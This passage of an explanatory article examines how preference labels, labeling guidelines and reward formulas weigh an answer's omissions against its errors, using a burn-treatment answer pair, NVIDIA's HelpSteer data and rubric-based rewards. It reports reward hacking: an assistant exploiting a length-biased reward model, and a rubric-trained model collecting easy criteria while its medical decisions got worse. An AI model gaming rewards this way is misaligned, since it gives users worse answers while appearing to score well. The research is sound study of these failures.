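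The paper calls length, clarity and completeness "surface" features, which is a questionable label for completeness. B is more complete than A because it includes advice about when to see a doctor, and that could be the most important safety information in either answer. The study's own rating scale gives −1, a clinically meaningful failure, to answers that omit key constraints. Some of what the paper describes as surface appeal may therefore be clinicians correctly penalizing an omission.

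Comparisons of whole models are harder to interpret. Clinicians liked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B best, but 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings were failures, compared with 6.8% for Llama 3.3, which came second to last. Preference rank and harmlessness failures are almost uncorrelated across the 12 models in the paper's main results table, but one of the paper's figures gives a rank correlation of −0.64. The models also answered different sets of questions, and some had to interpret heart tracings, which they did very badly.

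In these data, the preferred answers tended to be longer, but longer answers failed on accuracy about 50% of the time, compared with 24% for shorter ones. The models that clinicians preferred also tended to be more accurate when answers were short (a correlation of 0.62), but there was almost no correlation when answers were long (0.01). Difficult cases may explain part of this, since they probably lead to both longer answers and more errors.

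### What predicts the preferred answer

Most preference data come from people with less expertise than these clinicians. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million preference pairs on about 300,000 questions, mostly from Reddit and Stack Exchange. For those sites, one answer counts as preferred to another if users scored it higher despite its appearing later.

The researchers sampled 5,074 pairs and used software, including language models, to score every answer on nine qualities. They then fitted a logistic regression that predicts the preferred answer from the differences between the scores. The regression has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, with the reward gap equal to the weighted sum of the differences. Coherence had the largest weight, at 0.59, followed by completeness at 0.41. Factuality had a weight of only 0.05.

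If the illustrative scores for the burn pair are taken at face value and the answers are otherwise equal, these weights make B's 3-point lead on completeness worth 1.22 and A's 2-point lead on accuracy worth 0.10. B is ahead by about 1.1, so the formula predicts that 75% of people would prefer B. The rule in *RAG-QA Arena* favors A instead.

The weights don't directly show what people care about. Relevance had a weight of −0.31, but people probably don't dislike relevant answers. The researchers suggest that wordy answers may score well on relevance but still lose. Relevance may also overlap with other qualities in the model, which would make the individual weights hard to interpret. Factuality could have a low weight because readers missed the errors, because the two answers seldom differed in accuracy, or because the software measured accuracy badly. The whole model predicted only 68% of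 preferences correctly, about as many as GPT-4o did.

If readers did miss the errors, a reward model trained on their votes would learn to favor complete, coherent answers but learn little about whether those answers are true.

### Why omissions and errors are not equally visible

A labeler who doubts B's advice can search for "ice on a burn" and find the American Burn Association's warning. An omission leaves no statement to look up, so to notice one, the labeler needs to check the answer against the question, know what a good answer contains, or see the missing information in the other answer.

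Comparing two answers can therefore make an omission easier to notice than an error, even though errors are easier to confirm. B's advice about doctors immediately shows what A lacks, but A contains nothing about ice that would make a labeler doubt B. A labeler with no medical knowledge and little time would probably notice A's omission, miss B's error and choose B.

When both answers leave out the same thing, such as genetics in the question about baldness, comparing them doesn't reveal the omission, and the label can't penalize it.

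Omissions are hard to mark, even for experts who notice them. Sachdeva and colleagues asked their experts to highlight faulty text, but missing information has no text to highlight, so the experts had to mark a passage that should have said more. One did this with an answer that used the band AC/DC to explain copyright, noting that it didn't mention creative works other than music and lyrics. The researchers trained a model on such annotations to identify incomplete passages and used its feedback to revise answers. People preferred the revised answers 84% of the time, which suggests that software can help with omissions that readers would otherwise overlook.

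Language models may have the same difficulty when they check each other. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) compared single models with councils of several models that worked out an answer together. The councils gave fewer harmful answers, but omissions accounted for 60.4% of the harm, compared with 44.5% for single models. The councils must therefore have reduced other kinds of harm proportionally more than omissions, probably because a model can challenge another's claim but may not think of something that none of them mentioned. The estimated difference in the share of harm from omissions is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 29 percentage points.

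### Which fault is worse

The case for treating omission as the worse fault is strongest when the missing information is a warning. A reader with a chemical burn could follow A's instructions correctly and still be seriously harmed, without seeing a false statement that might make them suspicious.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested language models on clinical consultations and found potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. For every model, most of these errors were failures to recommend something appropriate, rather than inappropriate recommendations. A hypothetical adviser that recommended nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Because that adviser never makes a false statement, step 1 of the truth-first rule, taken literally, would rank its silence above a detailed answer with one small error. Han and colleagues avoid this by defining truthful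 information as information that also helps to answer the question.

*IatroBench* (2026) scored harm from omissions separately from harm caused by what an answer recommended. Average omission scores for the six models tested ranged from 0.79 to 2.28. Average scores for harmful recommendations were below 0.5 for four models and about 0.6 for the other two. A language model assigned these scores, so they may reflect that model's standard for what an answer should include.

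These results show that omissions cause much of the harm in medical answers, but not that a particular omission is worse than a particular error. If models make few false statements and leave out a lot, omissions will account for most of the harm even if each error is more dangerous.

The case for treating error as the worse fault starts with the harm it can do to readers who act on it. Someone who trusts B may put ice on a burn that would have healed well under cool water, and end up worse off than if they had never asked. An incomplete answer can still be a sound basis for a second question. An error is harder to recover from because the reader first has to notice it, and B gives its advice about ice as confidently as its correct advice.

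Whether the user can notice a fault depends partly on what they asked. The user in the burn example asked when to see a doctor, so they can see that A didn't answer and ask again. They have no similar cue that ice is a mistake, which favors A. If the user had asked only how to treat a burn, they might never realize that a warning was missing, and the case for A would be much weaker. Guidelines could tell labelers to penalize an omission more heavily when the user would have no reason to ask about the missing information.

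Considering the stakes can reverse the preference, because the labeler has to weigh many small injuries from B's advice to use ice against a few neglected serious burns. A labeler who puts accuracy first chooses without considering how many injuries of either kind would result.

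## HelpSteer's ranking rules and its seven preference options

The truth-first rule favors answer A because B contains an error. NVIDIA's guidelines put a different quality first and seem to favor B. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) published these guidelines in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, along with a dataset of about 7,000 preference pairs. NVIDIA hired the labelers through the contractor Scale AI. They first rated each response separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better response, recorded how much better it was, and wrote a justification.

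### Instructions first, correctness second

The 2024 guidelines rank four qualities:

1. Instruction following: the response does everything the prompt asks, and the core requests count most.
2. Correctness: the facts are right. Labelers should search the internet when unsure, and should treat an incomplete answer as less correct than a complete one.
3. Formatting: the layout suits the content.
4. Clarity: the response is easy to understand and has no irrelevant padding.

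Labelers should resolve trade-offs in favor of the higher-ranked quality. Read strictly, this rule is lexicographic. A labeler would compare correctness only if both responses followed the instructions equally well, just as alphabetical order depends on the second letter only when the first letters match.

B answers both of the user's questions about the burn and A answers only one, so B wins at the first step and the labeler doesn't have to consider the ice. The truth-first rule is also lexicographic, but its first criterion is truth.

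This is an interpretation, since none of NVIDIA's published examples compares a response that follows the instructions better with one that is more accurate. In the closest example, the prompt asks for a list with lower-case letters, and the worse response both uses capitals and gets its facts wrong. A labeler could argue instead that bad advice about ice fails the request to explain treatment, so neither answer follows every instruction. The labeler could also take "favor" to mean giving instruction following more weight, so a serious error could still outweigh a small omission.

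### Two ways to be "much better"

After choosing a winner, the labeler picks one of three strengths. "Slightly better" is for minor differences or matters of taste, and the guidelines rule it out if the responses differ in instruction following or correctness. "Better" is for a clear winner, for example when the other response is still appropriate. "Much better" is for a significant difference, and the conditions for it include these two:

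- One answer is correct and the other isn't.
- One answer follows all the instructions and the other does not.

Under the first condition, A is much better than B, and under the second, the reverse is true. Two labelers could therefore use the guidelines to justify rating the burn pair at opposite ends of the scale.

NVIDIA probably meant the priority order to decide which response wins and the strength rules to decide only by how much. On that reading, B is much better. But one of the rules for "better" covers a winner that misses some instructions when the loser is "wrong". If one piece of harmful advice is enough to make B wrong, that rule describes a win for A, which a strict priority order would not allow.

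### Correctness and completeness on one scale

NVIDIA revised the guidelines for a larger dataset, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. It has 40,476 pairs, and more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions worked on it. Overall helpfulness now comes first in the priority order, followed by a combined rating for correctness and completeness (which includes instruction following), and then clarity. Length and complexity usually don't count.

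Omissions and errors lower the same score, which runs from 1 to 5. A response that is missing a little information can still get a 4, but only if it contains nothing misleading. A mix of correct and incorrect information gets a 3, so a small omission lowers the score less than even a minor error.

B would probably get a 3. A would get a 4 if its omission counts as small, but it leaves out half of what the user asked for, so a 3 seems at least as reasonable. The result has changed from a clear win for B to a narrow win for A or a close call. Labelers also tick boxes such as "Contains incorrect information" and "Key information is missing", so two responses with the same score can have different faults recorded.

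The new guidelines also tell labelers to judge the overall impact of mistakes rather than count them. NVIDIA's example is a question about who won the Euro 2024 soccer tournament. An answer that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong is better than one that gets both right but names England. A labeler who applied this to the Berlin Wall question would probably prefer the full page with one wrong date to the single true sentence.

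Labelers also rate each answer's overall helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the strength of their preference must now match the difference between the two ratings. A slight preference allows a difference of at most 1 point, and "much better" requires at least 2. A labeler who gives both burn answers a 3 should therefore record a slight preference, which the 2024 rules prohibited for this pair. The revision also softened one of the two conflicting conditions for "much better". Labelers now choose it when one answer is entirely correct and the other contains a "major mistake".

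Labelers following the 2025 guidelines would not have judged the burn pair, because they had to flag and skip any prompt that asked for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. This is a sensible precaution, since most of the labelers aren't doctors or lawyers, but it removes many of the prompts where choosing between an omission and an error matters most.

### Seven options and no tie

Both datasets use the same seven options. Six are preferences, coded from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to 3 ("Response 2 is much better") with no 0. The seventh is "Neither response is valid", for pairs in which both responses are so bad that choosing the better one is pointless.

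Wang and colleagues left out a tie option to reduce "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and make labelers look more closely at small differences. Under the 2025 guidelines, a labeler who still considers two responses tied, for example because their faults balance, should rate the shorter one slightly better. This makes tie-breaking consistent, but the label looks the same as one from a labeler who found the shorter response slightly better.

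Despite the rule, preferred responses in the English-language parts of the 2025 dataset were 9% to 19% longer on average. When Wang and colleagues trained an assistant with a reward model based on those parts, its average answer on one benchmark grew from about 1,800 characters to 6,900. They think the reward model had learned to give longer answers higher scores and the assistant exploited this. Longer answers have more room to be complete, so labels that penalize omissions may add to this problem.

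Labelers had no tie option, but in the 2024 data, 7.6% of the written justifications never stated which response was better. Some claimed that the two were equal. Others listed the strengths and weaknesses of each without comparing them, or compared particular qualities without concluding that either response was better. Labelers might have written these because they found the responses incomparable or because they were in a hurry. NVIDIA left these comments out of its justification data because they didn't fit the required format.

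### From "slightly better" to a loss function

Meta had earlier used a strength scale for its Llama 2 assistants. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how labelers had to choose one of two responses and then mark it as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". The last label covers both tiny differences and uncertainty, but labelers still had to pick a winner. Meta's helpfulness reward model matched labelers' choices on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs in Meta's own test set, but on only 54.7% of the "negligibly better/unsure" pairs, which is little better than guessing.

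Meta used the strengths by adding a margin m to the Bradley-Terry loss:

margin loss = ln(1 + e^(−(d − m))),

where d is the reward gap, as before. The margin is larger for stronger preferences. With a margin of 3, a gap of 3 has the same loss as a gap of 0 would have without a margin, so training keeps trying to widen it. Meta found that this made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs with a clear difference.

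NVIDIA's alternative multiplies the loss by the strength:

scaled loss = m × ln(1 + e^(−d)),

where m is 1, 2 or 3. This has the same effect as including a "much better" pair in the data three times. The table compares the losses for a pair with a strength of 3. The numbers in parentheses, which follow from the formulas, show how hard a training step pushes the scores apart.

| Reward gap | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
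|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (right by a lot) | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.69 (0.50) | 0.15 (0.14) |
| 1 (right by a little) | 0.31 (0.27) | 2.13 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.81) |
| −3 (wrong by a lot) | 3.05 (0.95) | 6.00 (1.00) | 9.15 (2.86) |

The margin mostly affects pairs that the reward model already gets right. When the model is badly wrong, the margin nearly doubles the loss but hardly changes the gradient, which cannot exceed 1. The scaled loss has three times the gradient of the plain loss whatever the gap between the two rewards, so its extra effect is mostly on pairs the model gets wrong.

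Scaling also makes the reward gap depend on how strongly labelers felt, as well as how often they chose each answer. Suppose a dataset has three pairs much like the burn pair. In one, labelers call the accurate answer much better, and in the other two they call the complete answer slightly better. If the reward model gives all three the same gap, the plain loss is lowest when that gap implies a 33% chance that the accurate answer wins. With the scaled loss, the strong label counts three times, so the best prediction is 3/5, or 60%.

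That may be what a developer wants, since one serious injury can matter more than two small inconveniences. But it only works if labelers use the scale the same way. In the 2025 dataset, labels from Scale AI were most often around "better", while those from Translated, the contractor for languages other than English, clustered near the middle. Wang and colleagues suggest the contractors may have trained people differently or the multilingual prompts were easier. If training is the reason, the same opinion could count twice as much when it came from Scale AI.

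NVIDIA compared the losses on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The second column is for models that NVIDIA first trained to predict helpfulness ratings.

| Loss | Trained from scratch | Trained on ratings first |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

A further adjustment raised the best RewardBench score to 94.1, ranking the model first among more than 140 in October 2024. By 2025 NVIDIA had stopped using RewardBench because the top models scored above 95% and the correct answer in some test pairs could be guessed from formatting.

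The scaled loss also has only a small advantage, about one point on RewardBench, which is hard to interpret because NVIDIA reported the training checkpoint that scored best on that same benchmark. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Skywork-Reward* that the plain loss consistently beat the alternatives they tried. However, another reward model had labeled about 73% of their pairs, so their result may not apply to preference strengths that people recorded. NVIDIA used the scaled loss again for the 2025 dataset.

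### The pairs that NVIDIA removed

NVIDIA asked three to five people to label each pair in the 2024 dataset. It kept the three most similar labels, averaged them and rounded the result. It then removed two kinds of pairs:

- About 10% of pairs had a spread of more than 2 points even among the three most similar labels. For example, labels of −3, −1, 2 and 3 reduce to −1, 2 and 3, which have a spread of 4.
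- Another 22% had an average that rounded to 0, as with labels of −1, −1 and 1.

Together these steps removed about 30% of the pairs, because the 22% is a share of the pairs left after the first step. NVIDIA also discarded "Neither response is valid" labels in 2024, and in 2025 it removed any pair that received at least one such label.

Agreement between labelers rose as the pairs were removed. NVIDIA measured it with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw labels, 0.843 after the first step and 0.878 after the second.

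Most of that rise follows from the procedure. The scale has no 0, so labels that differ by at most 2 can favor opposite responses only if they are all "slightly better". Their average then rounds to 0 and the pair is dropped. In every remaining pair, the labels that NVIDIA counted all favor the same response. The 0.878 therefore measures the consistency of the selected labels, and 0.489 is a better guide to how much people agreed. The same caution applies to the 0.890 that Wang and colleagues report for the 2025 dataset, which went through similar filters.

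The filtering seemed to improve the reward model. When Wang and colleagues put back the pairs with widely spread labels, the RewardBench score fell from 93.7 to 92.7, and when they also used all the labels instead of the three most similar, it fell to 92.3. Scores fell even in the category that compares good responses with great ones, from 85.7 to 84.2 and then 82.2. Some of the discarded labels were probably mistakes. But every RewardBench pair has a designated winner, so its scores don't measure how the filters affected the model on pairs where reasonable people disagree.

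The filters are most likely to remove those pairs. Suppose labelers follow the 2024 rules and never call either burn answer slightly better, but each is equally likely to choose A or B. With three labelers, the pair stays in the dataset only if all three agree, which happens 25% of the time. If 90% of labelers preferred A, it would stay 73% of the time. The filters therefore make the labels cleaner but leave fewer hard pairs in the dataset.

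Adding labelers makes a hard pair more likely to stay in the dataset, but the final label doesn't show that they disagreed. If each labeler is equally likely to prefer either response, four labelers split two against two 37.5% of the time, and the pair is kept the other 62.5%. With five, at least three always prefer the same response, so the pair is always kept. If their labels are −3, −3, 2, 3 and 3, NVIDIA's procedure keeps the last three and records "much better". The pair is then used in training as a clear case, with triple weight under the scaled loss, even though two labelers strongly preferred the other response.

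### What forcing a choice recovered

NVIDIA's labelers rated each response before comparing the two, so we can check whether the forced choice added anything. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, 45.5% showed a consistent preference. Wang and colleagues conclude that comparisons can reveal differences too fine for a five-point rating. That makes sense, since two responses can both deserve a 3 even when one is slightly better.

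NVIDIA's training results also support asking labelers to compare responses directly. A reward model already trained on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0. Further training on pairs constructed from those same ratings left its score at 92.9, while training on the direct comparisons raised it to 93.7, so the comparisons seem to contain some information that the ratings lack. The results don't show that labelers should have to pick a winner, because NVIDIA did not test a version with a tie option.

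The other 54.5% of equally rated pairs are evidence against forcing a choice. NVIDIA made people choose between the responses, found no consistent preference, and excluded these pairs from training. With a tie option, it might have identified many of them directly.

The 45.5% may also overstate how often labelers shared a real preference. If they picked at random between the two "slightly better" options, the three most similar labels would agree 25% of the time with three labelers, 62.5% with four and always with five, by the same calculation as for the burn pair. How 45.5% compares with chance therefore depends on how many people judged each pair. The tie-breaking rule could also produce agreement if three people considered two responses equal and each chose the shorter one.

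Shared priorities can make labelers agree on differently flawed pairs. Three labelers might rate responses A and B as equally helpful, then all choose B because it follows instructions better and the 2024 guidelines put instruction following first. The label is useful to a developer who wants that priority, but the agreement would show only that the labelers applied the same rule. NVIDIA could have reversed their choice by putting correctness first.

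## Turning per-attribute scores into one preference, from UltraFeedback to rubrics

NVIDIA's labelers rated every response on five qualities and also chose the winner themselves. A developer can instead calculate the winner from the ratings, so that nobody has to decide whether A or B is the better answer about the burn. But the developer has to choose a formula, and different sensible formulas can give different winners.

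### Formulas for the burn pair

The illustrative scores give A 5 for accuracy and 2 for completeness, and B 3 and 5.

| Formula | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 3.5 | 4.0 | B |
| Average with accuracy weighted at 0.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 | Tie |
| Average with accuracy weighted at two thirds | 4.0 | 3.67 | A |
| Worst attribute | 2 | 3 | B |
| Accuracy first | 5 | 3 | A |

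An average lets one quality make up for another at a fixed rate. In a plain average, one point of completeness offsets one point of accuracy, but if accuracy has a weight of two thirds, it takes two points of completeness. Here B leads by 3 points on completeness and A leads by 2 on accuracy, so A wins only if the weight on accuracy is above 3/(3 + 2), or 0.6.

The other two formulas don't let one quality make up for another this way. Under the worst-attribute formula, a response is only as good as its lowest score, so no improvement in A's accuracy could offset its 2 for completeness. Under the accuracy-first formula, which ranks attributes strictly as some written guidelines do, no amount of completeness can offset even a small loss of accuracy. Counting the attributes each response wins gives a tie, since A and B win one each, and with three attributes this method can produce preference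 cycles.

The formulas also differ in how much they depend on the scales. An average makes sense only if a point means about as much on one scale as on the other. Suppose raters were told to give dangerous advice a 1 for accuracy instead of a 3. B's plain average would fall to 3.0 and A would win, although neither answer has changed.

The worst-attribute formula works only if a given score is equally bad on both scales. If the completeness scale ran from 3 to 7 instead of 1 to 5, both averages would rise by 1 and B's would still be higher. But A's worst score would be 4 and B's would be 3, so the worst-attribute formula would pick A instead of B. Accuracy first has neither problem because it uses only the order of the scores on each scale.

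### UltraFeedback's plain average

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used the plain average on a large scale in *UltraFeedback*. They collected about 64,000 prompts and had four language models from a pool of 17 answer each one. GPT-4 then rated the responses from 1 to 5 for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It rated one quality at a time, with a written description of each score, and saw all four responses together. In each pair, the response with the higher average across the four ratings counted as better.

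Completeness isn't on the list, but an omission can lower the ratings for instruction following and helpfulness. In one published example, GPT-4 gave a short answer about when to take vitamin D a 3 for instruction following because it lacked detail, and gave two longer answers a 5. An error like B's could lower truthfulness, helpfulness and also honesty, which covers whether a response admits uncertainty. The burn answers might therefore get ratings like these:

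| | Instruction following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.0 |
| Answer B | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

If B lost one more point on honesty for recommending ice so confidently, A would win. The four qualities have equal weight, but a fault counts more if it lowers several ratings, so choosing which qualities to rate is also a kind of weighting.

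The pair might also be missing from the training data. Four responses to each prompt make six pairs, or nearly 384,000 in total, but Cui and colleagues trained on 340,025. They presumably left out the pairs with equal averages, which would include some whose different faults lowered both averages equally.

Later users simplified the data further. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA describe a conversion that labels the response with the highest average as chosen and picks the rejected response at random from the other three. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, object that such conversions label a pair with scores of 1 and 5 the same as a pair with 2 and 3. Losing the size of the gap matters for differently flawed pairs, because faults that offset each other tend to produce close averages. Cui and colleagues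 avoided the problem in their own reward model by using a margin loss, as Meta did, and setting a larger margin for a larger difference in averages.

UltraFeedback also tested whether separate ratings were worth collecting. GPT-4 had given each response an overall score from 1 to 10, and the researchers trained a second reward model on those scores instead of the averages of the separate ratings. The two models were within a percentage point of each other on three sets of human preferences. On the fourth, from WebGPT, the model trained on averages matched people's choices 65.2% of the time, and the model trained on overall scores 62.0%. The separate ratings may not be the reason for this difference. As the researchers note, GPT-4 gave the overall scores one response at a time, so it couldn't compare the responses as it did for the separate ratings.

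### Weights that depend on the prompt

It is hard to justify using the same weights for every prompt. Wang and colleagues argue that safety should count heavily when a prompt could easily lead to an unsafe response, and much less when the user wants help with a math problem. Their reward model, ArmoRM, predicts 19 ratings for each response, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network called a gating layer sets the weights based on the prompt. The weights can't be negative and add up to 1. Some developers instead keep safety out of the sum and train a separate model for it.

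If accuracy and completeness were the only ratings, A would win whenever the gating layer gave accuracy a weight above 0.6. It might do so for a medical question but not for a request to brainstorm party themes. The gating layer reads only the prompt, so it gives the same weights to every pair of answers to the burn question.

ArmoRM makes these weights visible, but they are learned from overall preferences, not set by hand. Training adjusts the gating layer until the weighted scores predict the winners in ten datasets of preference pairs. If the labelers behind those datasets often missed errors, the layer would learn to give accuracy too little weight.

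Most of the 19 ratings also tend to be higher for wordier responses. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity rating from each rating, so that the ratings no longer rise with verbosity on a reference dataset. This could penalize useful length as well as padding. B is longer partly because it explains when to see a doctor, so the correction could remove some of the credit it earns for completeness.

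ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry reward model it builds on. The gain may not come from the gating layer, however, because ArmoRM had additional training data and the published comparison doesn't include a version with fixed weights.

### Checklists written for one prompt

A rubric replaces a few broad ratings with a checklist of small criteria, often written for a single prompt. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), developers use rubrics to extend reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers software cannot verify.

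In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write the criteria, an average of 7.5 per prompt, with a reference answer as a guide. Another model checked which criteria a response met. The reward was the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. The researchers set the weights by category: 1.0 for "Essential", 0.7 for "Important", 0.3 for "Optional" and 0.9 for "Pitfall", which a response earns by avoiding a mistake.

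Suppose the burn answers differ on only two criteria, avoiding ice and explaining when to see a doctor. B loses 0.9 for recommending ice, which the rubric lists as a pitfall. A omits the explanation, so it loses 0.7 and wins if the rubric labels that criterion "Important", but it loses 1.0 and B wins if the label is "Essential". The preference therefore depends on which label a language model chose when it wrote the rubric.

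The preference also depends on how finely the rubric divides the subject. If the rubric lists infection, slow healing and chemical burns as three separate "Important" reasons to see a doctor, A loses 2.1 for the same omission and B wins easily.

Gunjal and colleagues found that the weights made little difference on average. On 1,000 health prompts, an assistant trained with the full rubrics scored 37.2%, and one trained without the category labels scored 38.8%. But the average doesn't show how the assistant handled cases where each response meets a criterion the other misses, and only in those cases can the weights change the winner. If one response meets every criterion the other meets and at least one more, it wins under any positive weights.

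Gunjal and colleagues got their best results without a formula. A judge model read the whole rubric, including the category labels, and gave the response a single rating from 1 to 10. The researchers describe fixed weights as easier to interpret but potentially brittle. The judge can adapt to the case, but its rating doesn't show how it weighed ice against the missing advice.

Researchers have since tried other ways to set the weights. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses four classes, the highest of which is "contraindication", a medical term for something to avoid. Ice would probably belong in that class, so A would start with an advantage if each fault were one criterion. During training, the weights shift toward the kinds of criteria the assistant keeps failing, within limits meant to preserve the original priorities.

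*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) borrows a statistical model from exam design to estimate a response's quality from the pattern of criteria it meets, much as an exam estimates ability from right and wrong answers. In models of this kind, a criterion counts more if it separates good responses from bad ones more sharply. The method is meant for rubrics whose criteria all reflect one shared quality, and it's doubtful that avoiding ice and mentioning a doctor both reflect the same one.

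### Equal weights with unequal effects

Some judge models report how confident they are that a response meets a criterion, instead of answering yes or no. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that giving such criteria equal weights doesn't make them count equally. A criterion's influence depends on the difference between the judge's average score for responses that meet it and for responses that don't.

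Suppose this difference is 20 points for explaining when to see a doctor and 10 for avoiding ice. With equal weights, the omission counts twice as much as the error, and B wins. This could easily happen, since a judge with little medical knowledge would be less sure about the ice.

Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same difference can make the rankings less accurate. In one test, it reduced the share of response groups that Fan and colleagues ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though they used the true answers to rescale the scores. One reason is that rescaling a criterion with a small difference also magnifies the judge's random errors on it.

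That result doesn't apply to the burn pair. Fan and colleagues count a ranking as correct if responses that meet more criteria score higher, and ignore pairs that meet the same number. If A and B each miss one criterion, neither ranking is wrong by this standard. By the paper's formula, the reward gap between A and B comes entirely from the unequal differences and the judge's random errors.

### Making up for a serious fault with easy points

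Under a weighted sum, a response can also make up for a serious fault by meeting several minor criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines what happens when a model learns to do this. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with weighted medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench, a set of health conversations. Its score on the benchmark's detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria, which measure whether a response gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

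A language model applied both sets of criteria, so the scores aren't clinicians' judgments. But two judge models given no rubric also chose the untrained model's medical answers, one in 66% of comparisons and the other in 94%.

The paper's explanation is that a criterion earns the same reward however hard it is to meet. A reminder to stay hydrated, which is much easier to write, can earn as much as a correct decision about urgent care. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, naming one more concrete item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. After training, the model answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case. Shortening its answers by 42% left the score on the physicians' criteria about the same, so length wasn't the main problem.

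The researchers address this by grouping the criteria. A group counts only if the response meets every criterion in it and avoids a specified failure, such as delaying urgent care. Compared with the weighted sum, this raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8 and the score on the detailed rubrics to 35.0. The score on the physicians' criteria was still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

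Grouping alone doesn't determine which answer wins the burn pair. If treatment and advice about doctors are separate groups, A passes the first and B passes the second, assuming the rest of A's treatment advice meets the rubric. The answer that passes the more heavily weighted group then wins. If everything is in one group, both answers get 0.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a stricter rule: a response that fails any essential criterion gets a total reward of 0. If avoiding ice and explaining when to see a doctor are both essential, both answers get 0, and training doesn't favor either one. The rule prevents minor points from making up for a serious fault, but it can't rank two responses that each have a serious fault.

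### Ratings that affect each other

A formula can weigh accuracy against completeness only if the ratings measure them separately. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that people have trouble rating them separately. Some of the responses shown to crowdworkers had been written by a model for a different prompt. There was no reason to expect more factual errors in these irrelevant responses, and the instructions said to judge facts independently of the prompt. The crowdworkers still marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first and let it influence the other ratings.

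Crowdworkers also missed more factual errors in assertive responses, judged against the researchers' own annotations. If a labeler liked B's thorough, confident answer and so raised its accuracy score from 3 to 4, B would average 4.33 with accuracy weighted at two thirds, and beat A's 4.0. The labeler's general impression would then have decided the winner, even though the formula gives accuracy priority.

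Hosking and colleagues also estimated how much weight people give different types of error in their overall scores. One group of crowdworkers marked ten types of error in 900 responses, and another rated the same responses from 1 to 5. The researchers then used regression to predict the overall scores from the errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the prompt had much less effect. Four types of error had no measurable effect, but each appeared in fewer than 1% of the responses, so there was little data for estimating their effects.

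The models in the study date from 2023, and later evidence on factuality is mixed. Factuality also had a low weight in the 2026 regression on votes from Reddit and Stack Exchange, but the clinicians in *Preferred, Not Safer* almost always chose the answer they rated as more accurate, perhaps because experts notice errors that other readers miss. Neither later study repeated the test with mismatched prompts.

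### The value judgment in a weight

A developer who chooses an accuracy weight is deciding how many injuries from ice to accept for each reader who learns to see a doctor. A critic could object that a number such as 0.5 makes this decision look like a technical setting. Choosing equal weights is also a judgment, because B wins with equal weights but would lose to A if accuracy had a weight of two thirds. Running experiments to find the best weights, as *RUBAS* (2026) does for the safety of AI agents, still requires someone to decide which test results count as best.

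A single overall label contains the same judgment but makes it harder to see. Hosking and colleagues say that an overall score "obscures" the trade-offs behind it. A labeler who prefers B may have given accuracy less than 60% of the weight, or may have missed the error about ice, and the label doesn't show which. With separate ratings, someone who disagrees with the developer's weights can change them and recalculate every label. They can also find the pairs whose winner changes when the accuracy weight goes from 0.5 to 0.7, and handle those differently.

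This is a good argument for keeping the separate ratings, but it doesn't show that a formula weighs them better than a person would. A labeler can treat an omission as more serious when the user has a chemical burn than when they touched a hot pan. A fixed formula can do this only if the ratings already reflect the difference.

Separate ratings may not produce a better reward model either. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained one model on helpfulness ratings alone and another on all five ratings. The helpfulness-only model did slightly better on RewardBench than the other, which scored 92.4. NVIDIA also didn't have to choose weights for the ratings, because its labelers had already weighed the qualities when they rated helpfulness. Because NVIDIA published the other four ratings too, outside researchers can fit a regression like Hosking and colleagues' to estimate how much each quality counted.

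## Refusals against mildly harmful help, from InstructGPT to safe completions

Accuracy and completeness both make an answer more useful. When one response avoids a risk by refusing to help, the labeler has to weigh usefulness against safety instead.

Suppose the user with the minor burn also asks whether they can take a relative's leftover prescription painkillers. The refusal says only that the assistant can't help. The helpful answer explains how to cool and cover the burn and when to see a doctor, but adds that one of the tablets should be fine. Most people who followed that advice would be unharmed, but a few could have a bad reaction. The request is borderline because the user only wants pain relief, but a full answer would encourage them to misuse a prescription drug.

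### Opposite priorities for training and evaluation

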